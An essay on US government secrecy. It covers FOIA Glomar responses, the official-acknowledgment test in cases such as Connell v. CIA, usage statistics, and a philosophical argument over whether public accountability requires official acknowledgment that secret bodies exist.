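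A careless agency falls between the two. Suppose officials refuse to answer about the two real partners and four of the other companies, but say "no records" about the remaining four. The reporter now has six refusals, two of which hide records. In general, if a fraction *p* of requests would turn up records, and officials refuse a fraction *q* of the requests that would not, the chance that a given refusal hides records is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Here *p* is 0.2.

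| Refusals where no records exist | Total refusals | Chance that a refusal hides records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 of 8 | 6 | 33% |
| 8 of 8 | 10 | 20% |

Navy regulations from 1998 contain the same warning. Officials had to refuse consistently, because answering "no record" to some requests and refusing to answer others would disclose the secret. For the same reason, an agency giving a Glomar response ordinarily does not search for the records. It has to decide whether to refuse based only on the subject of the request.

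Intelligence officials have a second reason to refuse to answer when they have no records. An adversary may learn from a truthful "no" that the agency is not watching someone or has no sources in some place. In a case about Syria, a CIA official swore that denying that records existed could reveal that the agency was unable to carry out the alleged operation. This concern is reasonable for requests about a named foreign official or a suspected operation, but weaker for requests about something a spy agency would obviously follow.

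Agencies do not always use the Glomar response consistently. According to the National Security Archive, the NSA once sent the journalist Jason Leopold a letter refusing to confirm or deny the existence of DISHFIRE, a program that collected text messages. In a second letter, the agency confirmed that the program existed while denying his request for faster handling.

Consistency also means that the reporter in the example loses eight truthful answers so that the agency can protect two. Agencies can reduce this loss by splitting a request. They search their open files and report what they find, and give a Glomar response only for files that would show a secret connection. The agency may then confirm that some records exist and refuse to say whether there are others.

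### How an agency defends the answer

An agency must base its refusal on one of FOIA's nine exemptions. In national security cases it usually cites Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and Exemption 3, which covers information that other statutes protect. Executive Order 13526 expressly lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is itself classified. The NSA can also rely on section 6 of its 1959 Act. Officials sometimes have little choice but to refuse. eCFR's *§ 2400.23 Prohibition*, a regulation for the White House science office, states that the office "shall refuse" to confirm or deny the existence of information whenever that existence is "classifiable" under an earlier order. The word "classifiable" seems to cover facts that nobody has yet classified.

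If the requester sues, an agency official submits a sworn declaration explaining what harm an answer would do or what protected information it would reveal. As in other national security cases, the judge asks only whether the explanation is logical or plausible, and the agency normally wins unless other evidence contradicts the declaration or suggests bad faith. The Supreme Court endorsed such deference in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), partly because a fact that looks trivial to a judge may be the one a foreign analyst needs to work out a secret.

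Exemption 3 is easier to use, because the agency has to show only that an answer would reveal a protected source or method. Courts often decide Glomar cases on this exemption without deciding whether an answer would cause damage.

A requester who defeats a Glomar response gains fairly little. The agency must admit whether it has records, but it can then withhold their contents under the same exemptions. It may also give a "no number, no list" response, admitting that it has documents but refusing to count or describe them. Courts accept this response only in unusual circumstances and on a particularly persuasive affidavit. Judge Douglas Ginsburg has pointed out that courts review a Glomar response under the ordinary standard for FOIA exemptions. An agency that admits only that it has records must therefore meet a stricter test than one that admits nothing.

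### The test for official acknowledgment

An agency loses the right to give a Glomar response if it has already officially acknowledged what it is trying to hide. The D.C. Circuit restated the test in *James Connell, III v. CIA* (2024). The requester must point to information that is as specific as the information requested, matches it, and was made public through an official and documented disclosure. To defeat a Glomar response, the earlier disclosure has to establish whether the requested records exist, but it does not have to reveal what is in them.

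The last part of the test is who made the disclosure. A statement binds an agency only if it comes from the agency or from an authorized representative of the body above it, such as its department. The CIA belongs to no department, so only its own officials, the president, or someone speaking for the president can acknowledge a secret on its behalf. Statements by Congress or another agency do not count, because they leave what courts call "lingering doubts".

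Four decisions suggest how narrowly judges apply these rules. Later appeals court opinions mention the first three, and *Glomar*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, mentions the fourth.

| Case | Public statement | Fate of the Glomar response |
|---|---|---|
| *Frugone v. CIA* (1999) | The government's personnel office wrote that the CIA held a man's employment records | Upheld |
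| *Wolf v. CIA* (2007) | A CIA director had read to Congress from dispatches about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, an assassinated Colombian politician | Rejected, but only for those dispatches |
| *Wilner v. NSA* (2009) | President George W. Bush and CIA director Michael Hayden had acknowledged a surveillance program | Upheld on whether the requesters were targets |
| *ACLU v. Department of Defense* (2018) | The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, had spoken about the CIA's intelligence role in a raid in Yemen | Rejected |

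*Frugone* is the hardest of these to defend on common-sense grounds. The personnel office had no obvious reason to be wrong about who kept the records, and it stated the fact in writing. *Wilner* is easier to justify, because a government can admit that it runs a surveillance program and still have good reason not to tell individuals whether they are targets. That refusal also makes it hard for them to show they have standing to sue.

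### Drones, tweets and a prison camp

In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the American Civil Liberties Union sought CIA records about drone strikes. The agency refused to confirm or deny having any, to hide whether it was involved in the strikes or even interested in them. President Barack Obama had already publicly acknowledged that the United States used drones against al-Qaeda. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had given a speech on how the government conducted the strikes, and CIA director Leon Panetta had answered questions about them.

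None of these officials had said that the CIA had documents on the subject. But the D.C. Circuit held that their statements left no doubt that some American agency operated drones. The judges wrote that it therefore "strains credulity" to suppose that an agency responsible for foreign intelligence had no interest in the subject. The CIA had to abandon its Glomar response, although it could still argue for withholding individual documents. The case suggests that a public statement that fails the strict matching test may still defeat a Glomar response by making the agency's explanation implausible.

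The *New York Times* also tried to use a president's words this way, but failed in the Syrian case that ended with the 2020 ruling on declassification. On July 19, 2017, the *Washington Post* reported that President Trump had ended a covert CIA program to arm and train rebels in Syria. Five days later, Trump wrote on Twitter that the paper had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to the rebels. The next day, he discussed the story again with the *Wall Street Journal*, and the *Times* asked the CIA for records of the program he had mentioned. The agency gave a Glomar response.

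Two of the three judges upheld the CIA's Glomar response in the Second Circuit's *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020). They thought Trump's tweet might have been admitting that he ended the payments, or might have been repeating claims he considered fabricated. He had also not mentioned the CIA, so an answer from the agency would still reveal something new about its interests. A general had discussed the end of the program at a conference, but he belonged to the Defense Department and could not speak for the CIA.

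Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. He found only the first meaning plausible, because payments can be massive and wasteful only if someone makes them. The *Post* had not described them that way, so Trump could not have been repeating its words. Katzmann also distinguished two kinds of doubt. When a leak or a former official reveals something, official silence preserves outsiders' doubt about whether it is accurate. The majority's doubt was about what the president meant, and Katzmann thought judges should not create that kind of doubt after a president has decided to speak.

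Katzmann's reading of the tweet is more natural. The majority had a better argument about the CIA, since Trump never named it. But the request covered any CIA records about the program, and it is hard to believe the agency had none about payments to Syrian rebels, whoever was making them. A trial judge in Washington had thought so too when he considered the same tweet in 2019, though the D.C. Circuit reversed him two years later. The two courts treated the drone statements differently from the tweet, partly because they were clearer and there were more of them, so a president who wants to acknowledge a program apparently has to do it in plain words.

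James Connell's case was about statements from outside the CIA. Connell represents one of fourteen prisoners whom the agency transferred to the military base at Guantanamo Bay in September 2006. In 2014 the Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation program, stating that these men "remained under the operational control of the CIA" after the transfer. Connell asked the agency for its records about that control from September 2006 to January 2007. The CIA searched a database of material it had already reviewed for release and found three documents. It refused to confirm or deny that it had any others showing a secret connection to the agency.

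The D.C. Circuit ruled for the CIA on August 6, 2024. The committee could not speak for the agency, even though CIA officials had commented on a draft and helped declassify the summary. The documents the CIA released did not help Connell much either. One was an agreement that put the prisoners under the "exclusive responsibility and control" of the secretary of defense.

Connell also argued that the Senate's summary, sworn testimony and a military judge's findings were at least evidence of more records and made the CIA's position implausible. The court refused to consider material from outside the agency for this purpose. Otherwise, it reasoned, a requester who failed the test for official acknowledgment could reuse the same statements in a different argument. It added that the evidence was weaker than Connell claimed, because some of it covered the wrong dates and the prison commander never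 named the CIA in the testimony.

The Second Circuit had been more open to such evidence in *Florez v. CIA* (2016). A man had asked the CIA for records about his father, a Cuban diplomat who defected. While the case was on appeal, the FBI released documents showing that it had followed the father for more than a decade and shared its findings with other agencies. The judges did not rule that the CIA's explanation was implausible, but they sent the case back so that the trial court could consider whether these disclosures weakened it.

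Connell asked the Supreme Court to resolve the difference between the two courts. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which ACLU lawyers filed for him, argued that judges in an ordinary FOIA case would have considered all of his evidence. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (May 2025) replied that the relevant question was whether an answer from the CIA would reveal its sources or methods, not whether records probably existed, and that Connell had not disputed that an answer would reveal them. It also argued that the National Security Act protects all sources and methods, "even publicly ascertainable ones".

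The government has a good case on the wording of the statute. But its argument goes beyond the reason courts have usually given for the rule about official statements, which is that some doubt remains until an agency speaks. If a statute protects even facts that anyone can find out, a requester cannot win by showing that no doubt remains. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025, without endorsing either side's reasoning, and the stricter rule still applies in Washington.

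### Official confirmation and common knowledge

The Supreme Court had already considered whether a widely known fact could still be a secret, in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, another Guantanamo prisoner, wanted evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment in 2002 and 2003. He asked a court to order testimony from James Mitchell and John Jessen, two contractors who had designed the CIA's interrogation program. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland. The American government had never confirmed this and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

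Most of the justices agreed that testimony from Mitchell and Jessen would confirm or deny that there had been a CIA site in Poland, and that this posed a "reasonable danger" to national security. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks Gitmo detainee's search for testimony about CIA torture* (2022) reports that six of them voted to end the request. Although the two men no longer worked for the CIA, the court treated confirmation by them as equivalent to confirmation by the agency because they had played a central part in the events.

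The case helps explain why the government may want to protect a fact that everyone knows. Part of the harm it feared would come from official confirmation itself. Foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA on the understanding that it will not reveal what they do. If the agency confirmed where it had held a prisoner, it would break that understanding even if newspapers had named the place for years. A foreign government may also tolerate an allegation more easily than an admission, as American officials had argued about satellites and Khrushchev described in the case of the U-2.

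The same argument can protect officials from embarrassment. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought that was happening in *Zubaydah*, and wrote in dissent, "We should not let shame obscure our vision." Preserving trust is a good reason to keep quiet about a prison on an ally's territory, but a weak reason for the CIA to refuse to discuss its own role at an American base. Connell used *Zubaydah* to argue that if statements by people outside an agency can do as much harm as official ones, they should also count as acknowledgment. The D.C. Circuit answered that the contractors were insiders and the Senate committee was not.

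### How often agencies use it

Nobody knows how many Glomar responses the government sends. Agencies must publish yearly FOIA statistics, but these count Glomar responses as full denials, together with ordinary refusals to release documents. Agencies are now also asked for the number in a separate annual report, but only if they choose to keep a count. The *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence includes a question on the number of full and partial Glomar responses in fiscal 2025, to be answered "if your agency tracks" them.

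The best figures on Glomar responses come from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which in 2022 sent FOIA requests to every federal agency asking for its Glomar letters or a count of them. By January 2024, nearly 300 agencies and offices had supplied data. They reported more than 5,000 Glomar responses for fiscal years 2017 to 2021, or about 1,000 a year, with little change over the period. Just over a third of the agencies had sent any.

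The NSA sent more than 2,700 Glomar responses, over half of the total. The Air Force's investigations office sent 608, the U.S. Marshals Service 282, and the Department of Veterans Affairs 202. The CIA had not supplied figures by March 2024, and the FBI had refused the request. Figures were also missing for the State Department and several immigration and law enforcement agencies, so the true total is certainly higher, perhaps much higher.

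Glomar responses are still a small part of what FOIA offices do. The government received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary*. Even five times the Reporters Committee's yearly figure would be about 0.3 percent of that total. But the practice is concentrated in agencies whose work is hardest for the public to observe by other means. The CIA handled only 2,603 requests in fiscal 2024, according to *CIA's requests ballooned in FY 2024* (Blutstein, 2025), so a few hundred Glomar responses would be a large share of its answers.

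The ACLU cites court decisions as evidence of growth. Its lawyers searched a legal database in 2024 and found the word "Glomar" in 608 federal decisions. Of these, 455 came from the previous fifteen years, or about 30 a year, compared with fewer than 5 a year before then. People now litigate over the response much more often, but this is weaker evidence that agencies give it more readily. Lawsuits also depend on requesters, and the Reporters Committee found a steady rate in the years it could measure.

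### The charge of overuse

Critics argue that the response has spread well beyond the kind of secret it first protected, and Law Street Media's *The Glomar Hustle* objects to the growing range of exemptions that agencies cite. The Reporters Committee's data partly support this complaint. Excluding the NSA, 79.2 percent of the reported responses cited Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement records, and 65.8 percent cited Exemption 6, which covers personal privacy. Agencies had cited every exemption at least once except the one for geological information about wells.

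If someone asks the FBI for its file on a neighbor, a reply that the file exists but is private would reveal that the neighbor had come to the FBI's attention. The FBI therefore has to refuse to confirm or deny that a file exists even for people it has never investigated, just as the CIA does for operations it has never run. Privacy cases have safeguards that national security cases lack. The person concerned can consent to disclosure, the privacy interest mostly ends at death, and a requester can argue that the public interest outweighs privacy. Someone who asks about a secret program cannot win by showing strong public interest.

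The more serious charge concerns national security. The ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Connell v. CIA* (2023) describes the response as a tempting opportunity for abuse, because an agency can defeat an entire request without explaining why any particular document is secret. The ACLU expects the D.C. Circuit's ruling to make this worse, because more than half of the decisions it counted came from courts in that circuit and agencies elsewhere look to them for guidance.

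Some responses seem hard to justify. The National Security Archive describes a case in which the NSA refused to confirm or deny having records about its work at an American intelligence facility in Mexico City, although a declassified Defense Department memo had described the NSA's role there. Under the D.C. Circuit's rule, a disclosure by a parent department can bind an agency within it, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the Archive's objection had a better legal basis than Connell's.

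In reply, the government's 2025 brief pointed out that courts already review Glomar responses under the same standards as other FOIA claims, and that the Supreme Court held in 2019 that judges should read FOIA's exemptions fairly rather than narrowly. Requesters who dislike the D.C. Circuit's rule can often sue in their home district, as Connell could have done in Maryland. Intelligence officials also rely on the argument from *Sims* that small facts can be pieced together to reveal a secret.

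The agencies also have a good reason to refuse to discuss some harmless subjects. As the example of the ten companies shows, if they refused only when they had something to hide, their refusals would give secrets away. A large number of Glomar responses is therefore not evidence of abuse by itself, but outsiders cannot tell a legitimate response from one that an official gives to hide a mistake.

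Judges are best placed to tell the difference, and the 1976 procedure gave them a way to do it. In Connell's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the CIA's explanation but conceded that the agency could arguably have given more detail about which sources and methods an answer would reveal. Connell had not challenged the declaration on that ground, so the court had little reason to ask for more.

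## The argument that accountability requires public knowledge of existence

Harriet Phillippi could challenge the CIA because she had already learned about its submarine project from the newspapers, and James Connell could do so because he had read a Senate report. Someone who has never heard of a program will not ask for its records or sue over it, so the agency never has to refuse. In *Deep Secrecy*, an article on how governments structure their secrets, Pozen (2010) calls this a problem of "prerequisite knowledge". It affects FOIA, the courts and any other system that depends on requests from outsiders. Pozen suspects that such systems may even encourage officials to hide the existence of a secret so that no one makes a request.

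This is the basis of an argument that a government must admit that a secret body exists before the public can hold it to account:

1. Accountability needs a forum that can question a body, judge it and impose consequences.
2. The public can be that forum only for bodies it knows exist.
3. Leaks do not suffice, because officials need not answer for what they have not admitted.
4. Delegated oversight, by cleared legislators, judges or inspectors, cannot fully replace the public.

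Therefore, acknowledgment is necessary for public accountability.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. The premise about delegated oversight is a reply to anyone who accepts the conclusion but thinks it doesn't matter because a good committee can do the public's job. The premise about leaks is also essential, because it turns a claim about what people know into a claim about what the government has said. Without it, the argument would show only that people must somehow find out.

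### What accountability requires

The argument takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the word had become a loose term of praise, and proposed a narrow meaning that researchers could test. The first of his seven conditions is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The others include the actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum's three powers listed in the first premise.

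Bovens thought that accountability requires some possibility of consequences, because without it an official who gives an account is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Bovens also denied that transparency amounts to accountability, because an agency can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it.

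The public is less obviously a forum in this sense. In an earlier handbook chapter, *Public Accountability*, Bovens (2005) allowed that a forum could be as diffuse as the general public. In 2007 he was more cautious about citizens' groups and panels, which often cannot judge or punish the agencies that report to them. Voters have more power, but they use it through a chain of delegation. They elect representatives, who supervise ministers, who supervise officials, and each can demand an account from the next.

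Voters cannot question the director of even a famous agency, so they hold it to account indirectly, by voting against a government that keeps a bad director. If they have never heard of the agency, they may still vote against that government, but the agency's conduct cannot be their reason.

Bovens's definition also supports the opposing argument, because it allows a body whose existence is classified to be accountable, though not to the public. A committee that meets in secret, questions an agency's director and can cut the agency's budget satisfies all seven conditions.

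### Deep and shallow secrets

The idea that a secret is worse when its existence is also hidden began in private law. Scheppele, in *Legal Secrets* (1988), studied how courts decide when one person must tell another something, such as when a psychiatrist must warn a woman that his patient wants to kill her. Scheppele called a secret shallow if the people it is kept from at least suspect that they are missing something, and deep if they have no idea. An employee who doesn't know that her boss held a closed meeting about her, for example, cannot decide whether to ask what happened there. For this reason, Scheppele thought the law should presume that deep secrets are unjust.

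The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the distinction to governments in 1996. Pozen then argued that the distinction was too simple for a state, where some officials know a secret, others suspect it and most citizens know nothing. He treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they learn it.

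His main example is an imaginary CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know about it, the secret is very deep. Telling several Justice Department lawyers adds few people but makes the secret much less deep, because their job is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. If the president announces that the prime minister must go "by any means necessary", outsiders can start guessing. If the public learns of the plot the day after the killing, the secret was still deep for most purposes, because nobody outside could have influenced the decision.

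On this scale, open secrets are the shallowest. An agency that reports to a legislative committee is a deeper secret, and one known only to its own staff is deeper still, though the public has heard of neither.

Depth also depends on how one describes the secret. During the Second World War everyone assumed that the American government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one of them was nuclear. The atomic bomb was a shallow secret if described as a new weapon, but a deep one if described as a nuclear weapon. Pozen's only general guidance for choosing between descriptions is to ask whether people had meaningful notice of what was going on. This complicates the premise that the public must know a body "exists", because most adults assume that their government has some secret offices, and it is unclear how much more specific their knowledge has to be.

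Pozen gives several reasons to think deep secrets do more harm than shallow ones. Their keepers hear no outside criticism and are more likely to fall into groupthink. Unhappy insiders have few people to complain to, so they may go straight to the press, as the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm did when he called the *New York Times* about warrantless surveillance. Pozen accepts that a deep secret can sometimes do good. For example, health officials who discover a new virus might prevent a panic by saying nothing until they understand it. But those officials also decide, without consulting anyone, that preventing a panic matters more than letting people take precautions.

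### Publicity about the decision to keep secrets

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson argued that some policies work only if they are secret, but citizens can consent only to what they know about. To reconcile secrecy with democracy, he proposed that the decision to keep secrets should itself be open to public debate. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) restates this as "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

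A city's residents, for example, can debate in public whether their police should use unmarked cars, and can ban the practice, without learning which cars are unmarked. Similarly, anyone can read the published rules for classifying documents without reading the classified documents.

In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), law professor Dakota Rudesill argued that secret law is harder to justify than secret facts. By secret law he meant legal rules that the government keeps secret, such as classified directives and the classified parts of congressional reports. He proposed that the government notify the public whenever it creates secret law, even if it does not release the text, and that such law normally carry expiry and publication dates. *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article, includes a related principle among its reform proposals, "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law".

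Neither of these proposals requires the government to name a particular body, so they support the argument for acknowledgment less than they may seem to. A public debate about whether the state may have hidden agencies at all would meet Thompson's requirement. Under Rudesill's proposal, if a directive like Truman's 1952 memorandum counted as secret law, Americans would have learned that the president had issued a secret directive that October, but not necessarily that it created the National Security Agency.

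Immanuel Kant's publicity principle also requires less than actual disclosure. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule the person is following, could not survive being made public. Pozen thinks deep secrets tend to fail this test because their keepers value them for escaping publicity. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test is hypothetical and applies only to the maxim, which may leave room for actual secrecy.

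Suppose officials hide a satellite agency under the rule "conceal an agency if admitting it would force foreign governments to protest". They could probably announce that rule without defeating its purpose, but not the rule "conceal an agency if voters would abolish it". Kant's principle therefore seems to condemn some hidden agencies and permit others, depending on why officials hid them.

### Rules for bodies nobody can name

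One objection to the premise that the public can hold only known bodies to account is that people can make rules for bodies they have never heard of, just as a speed limit applies to drivers the police have never met. A legislature could forbid any part of the government, public or secret, to open a citizen's mail without a judge's order. It could also require any official who sets up a secret body to report it to a designated committee within thirty days.

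Bovens's definition suggests a reply. He distinguishes accountability from control, which includes any means of directing what an organization does. Laws, orders and budgets can control an agency in advance without requiring it to explain itself afterwards. The public in this example has controlled the secret bodies, or tried to, but has not held them to account. If one of them opens mail illegally, nobody outside will know about it.

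The objection depends on delegated oversight, because somebody with access has to check. But under the law, voters can still ask the committee whether it received any reports this year and demand stricter rules if they don't like the answer.

Pozen would reject even a popular vote to permit deep secrets. He compares it to a vote to give up the right to vote, and doubts that people can rationally consent to actions about which they will not have "the faintest understanding". This objection is persuasive against a blanket permission but weaker against the mail law, which makes public what hidden bodies may not do and who will be told about them. Bodies created under that law would also be less deep secrets by Pozen's measures, since the public would know that they might exist and the committee would know about each one.

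Another problem for the premise is that people may know about an activity without knowing who performs it, as with the message-reading bureau described earlier. They could demand that a minister defend the practice and vote against him if he defended it poorly, but they could not ask whether the bureau wasted money or mistreated its staff. A more accurate premise would be that the public can judge only activities it knows something about. Knowing that a body exists is one way to learn about its activities, but it sometimes reveals little about them.

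### Leaks and the duty to answer

The argument against relying on leaks is that they supply information without obliging anyone to respond. A minister who has admitted nothing can decline to discuss the story, and a court will usually treat the matter as still secret. In Bovens's terms, a forum may now have questions, but the actor does not have to explain or justify anything.

That claim is too strong in general, because Bovens accepts that an obligation can be informal. Officials sometimes answer because silence has become politically damaging. Cathy Massiter's disclosures about MI5 led to a case in Strasbourg while the government was still refusing to confirm or deny them. In the United States, the fight between Congress and the Bush administration over interrogation methods began in June 2004, after someone leaked a Justice Department memo on torture, according to a congressional report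 that Pozen cites.

Pozen nevertheless considers leaks a poor substitute for rules that require disclosure. He calls leaks "too unreliable, partial, and belated", and adds that they can be destructive and may be crimes. The torture memo came out nearly two years after it was dated. The press revealed the CIA's secret prisons in late 2005, perhaps four years after the agency set them up.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar regarded unauthorized disclosure as perhaps the most effective check on the abuse of secrecy, but he did not trust it. A leaker may have seen only part of the evidence, may release only the part that suits a cause, and may be acting on a bureaucratic grudge. Readers cannot judge the motives of an anonymous leaker. Neither the leaker nor the editor who decides what is safe to print is elected.

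Sagar thought disclosure could be justified if it revealed clear evidence of wrongdoing, did not cause disproportionate harm and came from someone willing to be identified. The last condition is a heavy burden on people who may go to prison, but relaxing it brings back the problem of judging an anonymous source.

Widespread knowledge does not always weaken a government either. In Stalin's Soviet Union, according to Pozen, everyone knew that certain acts could send a person to a labor camp, but the state published no list of them. People knew enough to be afraid, while the lack of a list protected the policy from public scrutiny and foreign criticism. Though extreme, the case shows that people can know about an abuse and still have no way to challenge it.

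Acknowledgment also adds less to accountability than the premise implies. An official who has admitted that a program exists can still refuse to say anything else about it, as the Pentagon did with the NRO in the 1970s. The duty to answer comes from a statute, a court order or a legislature with power over the budget. Acknowledgment makes these easier to use, since a judge or legislator no longer has to establish that the program exists.

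### Overseers acting for the public

Supporters of delegated oversight can point out that citizens rarely examine even ordinary agencies themselves, but leave that to legislators, auditors and courts. It is not obvious why spy agencies should be different. Pozen largely agrees that overseers can stand in for the public when a secret is too dangerous to disclose. He suggests telling Congress if the public cannot know, telling other agencies if Congress cannot know, and encouraging more debate within the agency if even they cannot know.

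The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance grants nearly every request, and critics call it a rubber stamp. Pozen defends the court by arguing that it makes officials change some requests before it approves them, and that agencies prepare more carefully because they know a judge will read what they submit. A high approval rate could mean either that the court is weak or that officials send it only good applications.

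Pozen's account of Congress under George W. Bush is less encouraging. The administration often limited its most sensitive briefings to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the two houses and of their intelligence committees, and tried to stop them from sharing what they heard with other members or even with cleared staff. The briefings led to little resistance. Eight busy politicians without expert help are a weak forum for accountability, even if the law entitles them to hear the secret. Pozen thought that letting cleared staff attend would be the simplest and most important improvement.

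Sagar's objection would apply even to a well-staffed committee, because the secrecy that hides an agency also hides the work of its overseers. Suppose one committee approves everything an agency proposes, while another stops three illegal operations. If both must keep quiet, voters cannot tell which is better, so they cannot reward one or replace the other. Legislators may also grow too close to the agency, or use what they know for party advantage. Sagar doubted that judges could make up for these weaknesses, because they lack the knowledge to challenge predictions of harm and tend to defer to officials.

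*Democratic Constraints on Secrecy* notes that secrecy can put information beyond the reach of oversight bodies as well as citizens. When the public knows an agency exists, its overseers get help from journalists, former employees and people who think it has harmed them. Without that help, a committee depends heavily on what the agency chooses to show it. Britain's surveillance tribunal, for example, learned how officials really used secret orders to telephone companies only after a campaign group sued.

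These are good reasons to think that delegated oversight cannot fully replace public oversight, but they do not show that it achieves nothing. A committee with expert staff, the right to see any file and the power to stop spending may restrain a hidden agency more effectively than voters restrain one they know about.

### An admission thirty years late

A government could also admit the body's existence later. Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, made the case for delayed disclosure in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). He argued that citizens benefit when their government keeps secrets from rivals, but cannot tell whether officials are also using secrecy to hide corruption or incompetence. He proposed investigating afterwards, through legislatures with real powers of inquiry, freedom of information laws that cover national security, and a free press. The expectation of later exposure gives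 officials a reason to behave well and citizens a reason to trust them in the meantime.

This fits Bovens's view that accountability is mainly retrospective. It also challenges the argument for acknowledgment, which seems to require that the public know about a body while it operates.

Suppose a government founds a secret office in 1990 to listen to the telephone calls of trade union leaders, closes it in 2000 and admits everything in 2020. People can now read the files, a court may compensate the surviving victims, and the legislature can forbid anything similar. But the director has died, and the minister responsible is eighty-five and long retired. He won two elections while the office was running, and no voter could take the office into account.

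Now suppose that immediate exposure would have done 100 units of damage to the minister's reputation and career, and that this damage falls by 10 percent for each year of delay. After *t* years, it is 100 × 0.9^*t*.

| Years until disclosure | Remaining cost to the minister |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 30 | 4 |

The rate is invented, and some politicians care a lot about how historians will remember them. But at almost any plausible rate, a five-year delay would deter far better than a thirty-year one.

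Deterrence also depends on whether the minister expected the disclosure. A law in 1990 requiring the government to reveal the office by a certain date would have given him some reason to be careful, but a decision his successors made in 2020 could not have influenced him. If the public has never heard of a body, the government can also miss the deadline for revealing it without anyone noticing. Some archivist, court or committee therefore has to know about the body from the start and have the power to enforce the deadline.

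Colaresi's approach therefore relies on delegated oversight during the delay, but it addresses part of Sagar's objection. If the committee's records also become public eventually, its members have a reason to do their work properly, and voters can at least judge whether the system deserves to continue. Pozen allows that delayed disclosure may sometimes be the best practical option. But when an agency is still operating, delayed disclosure comes too late for the public to change what it is doing.

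### A hidden program in a known agency

In each of two hypothetical countries, forty engineers secretly copy every citizen's bank records. In the first, the engineers work for a well-known intelligence agency with a published address and a director who appears before the legislature. In the second, they have their own bureau, whose existence is classified. Neither country has a law that mentions bank records, and no outsider in either suspects the program.

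If accountability depends on whether the public knows that the body exists, only the first country has met the requirement. Yet citizens of both are equally ignorant of what is happening to their bank records. A government could satisfy the requirement for every new program by putting it inside an agency the public already knows about. A classified AGI program in a known department would raise the same problem.

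The known agency makes it easier to investigate a suspicion. A suspicious legislator in the first country has someone to summon, an inspector may already have the right to look through the agency's files, and anyone who learns of the program knows whom to sue. But these advantages do little to make anyone suspect that the program exists.

Applying the requirement to activities would make more sense, but it would then need a limit, because no intelligence agency could announce every operation. The rule could require notice of any kind of activity that people could not reasonably expect from the published law. Most citizens assume that spies follow suspected foreign agents, so an agency would not have to disclose each case. But the government would have to disclose, in general terms, a practice of copying everyone's bank records, because most citizens would not expect it. This resembles the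 foreseeability test that the British tribunal applied in 2016.

### Necessary, sufficient and minimal

People who argue for acknowledgment often fail to distinguish three claims: that it is necessary for public accountability, that it is sufficient, and that it is the smallest useful disclosure.

Accountability does not strictly require the public to know that an agency exists. A leak can produce an inquiry the government did not want, and people can hold a minister responsible for an activity without knowing which office carries it out. A weaker version of the argument holds, because the public cannot judge what a particular body has done unless it has some reliable notice of the body's activities and someone is obliged to answer for them. Leaks meet these conditions only occasionally, and delegated oversight informs a few people who may not be able to tell anyone else. Official acknowledgment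 is the most dependable way to start, which is a good reason to demand it.

Public knowledge that a body exists is not enough to make it accountable. Few people would openly argue that it is, but it is easy to assume. Of Bovens's seven conditions, acknowledgment mainly helps with the first, because it identifies the actor. It also gives people somewhere to send their questions. It does not reveal the body's conduct, oblige the body to explain that conduct or give anyone the power to impose consequences. Condon, a law professor, draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal conduct. People may know which agency is keeping such a secret and still be unable to find out that it is breaking the law.

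A government could help the public by revealing less than a secret body's name, or something quite different, so the claim that acknowledgment is the smallest useful disclosure may be wrong. The table lists some possibilities.

| What the government discloses | What people could do with it |
|---|---|
| A law allows secret bodies and requires reports to a committee | Argue for repeal; ask the committee whether it receives the reports |
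| The number of secret bodies | Notice an increase and ask for the reason |
| A notice that the president has issued a secret directive | Press their representatives to read it |
| The name of one secret body | Request its records; call for its director to testify |
| An activity, without the name of the body responsible | Debate it, restrict it or challenge it in court |

A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from a bare number, though officials could keep the number low by putting several programs in one office. If the government disclosed a name such as "Office of Special Projects", people would know where to write but almost nothing about what to ask. The last disclosure in the table would be the most useful to most citizens, but it could also be the most damaging if an adversary can escape an activity by knowing about it. A government that wants to reveal as little as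 possible therefore has to compare the harm and value of each disclosure, rather than assume that naming the body is the cautious choice.

Pozen's own proposals are mostly of this limited kind. He suggests that Congress require officials to report the types of activity they undertake and the legal authority they rely on, but let them withhold the details. He also describes Sweden's practice of listing official documents in a register, and a proposal by Heidi Kitrosser, another law professor, that the president publish a notice after changing or waiving a published executive order, which would let outsiders see that a rule had changed and ask why.

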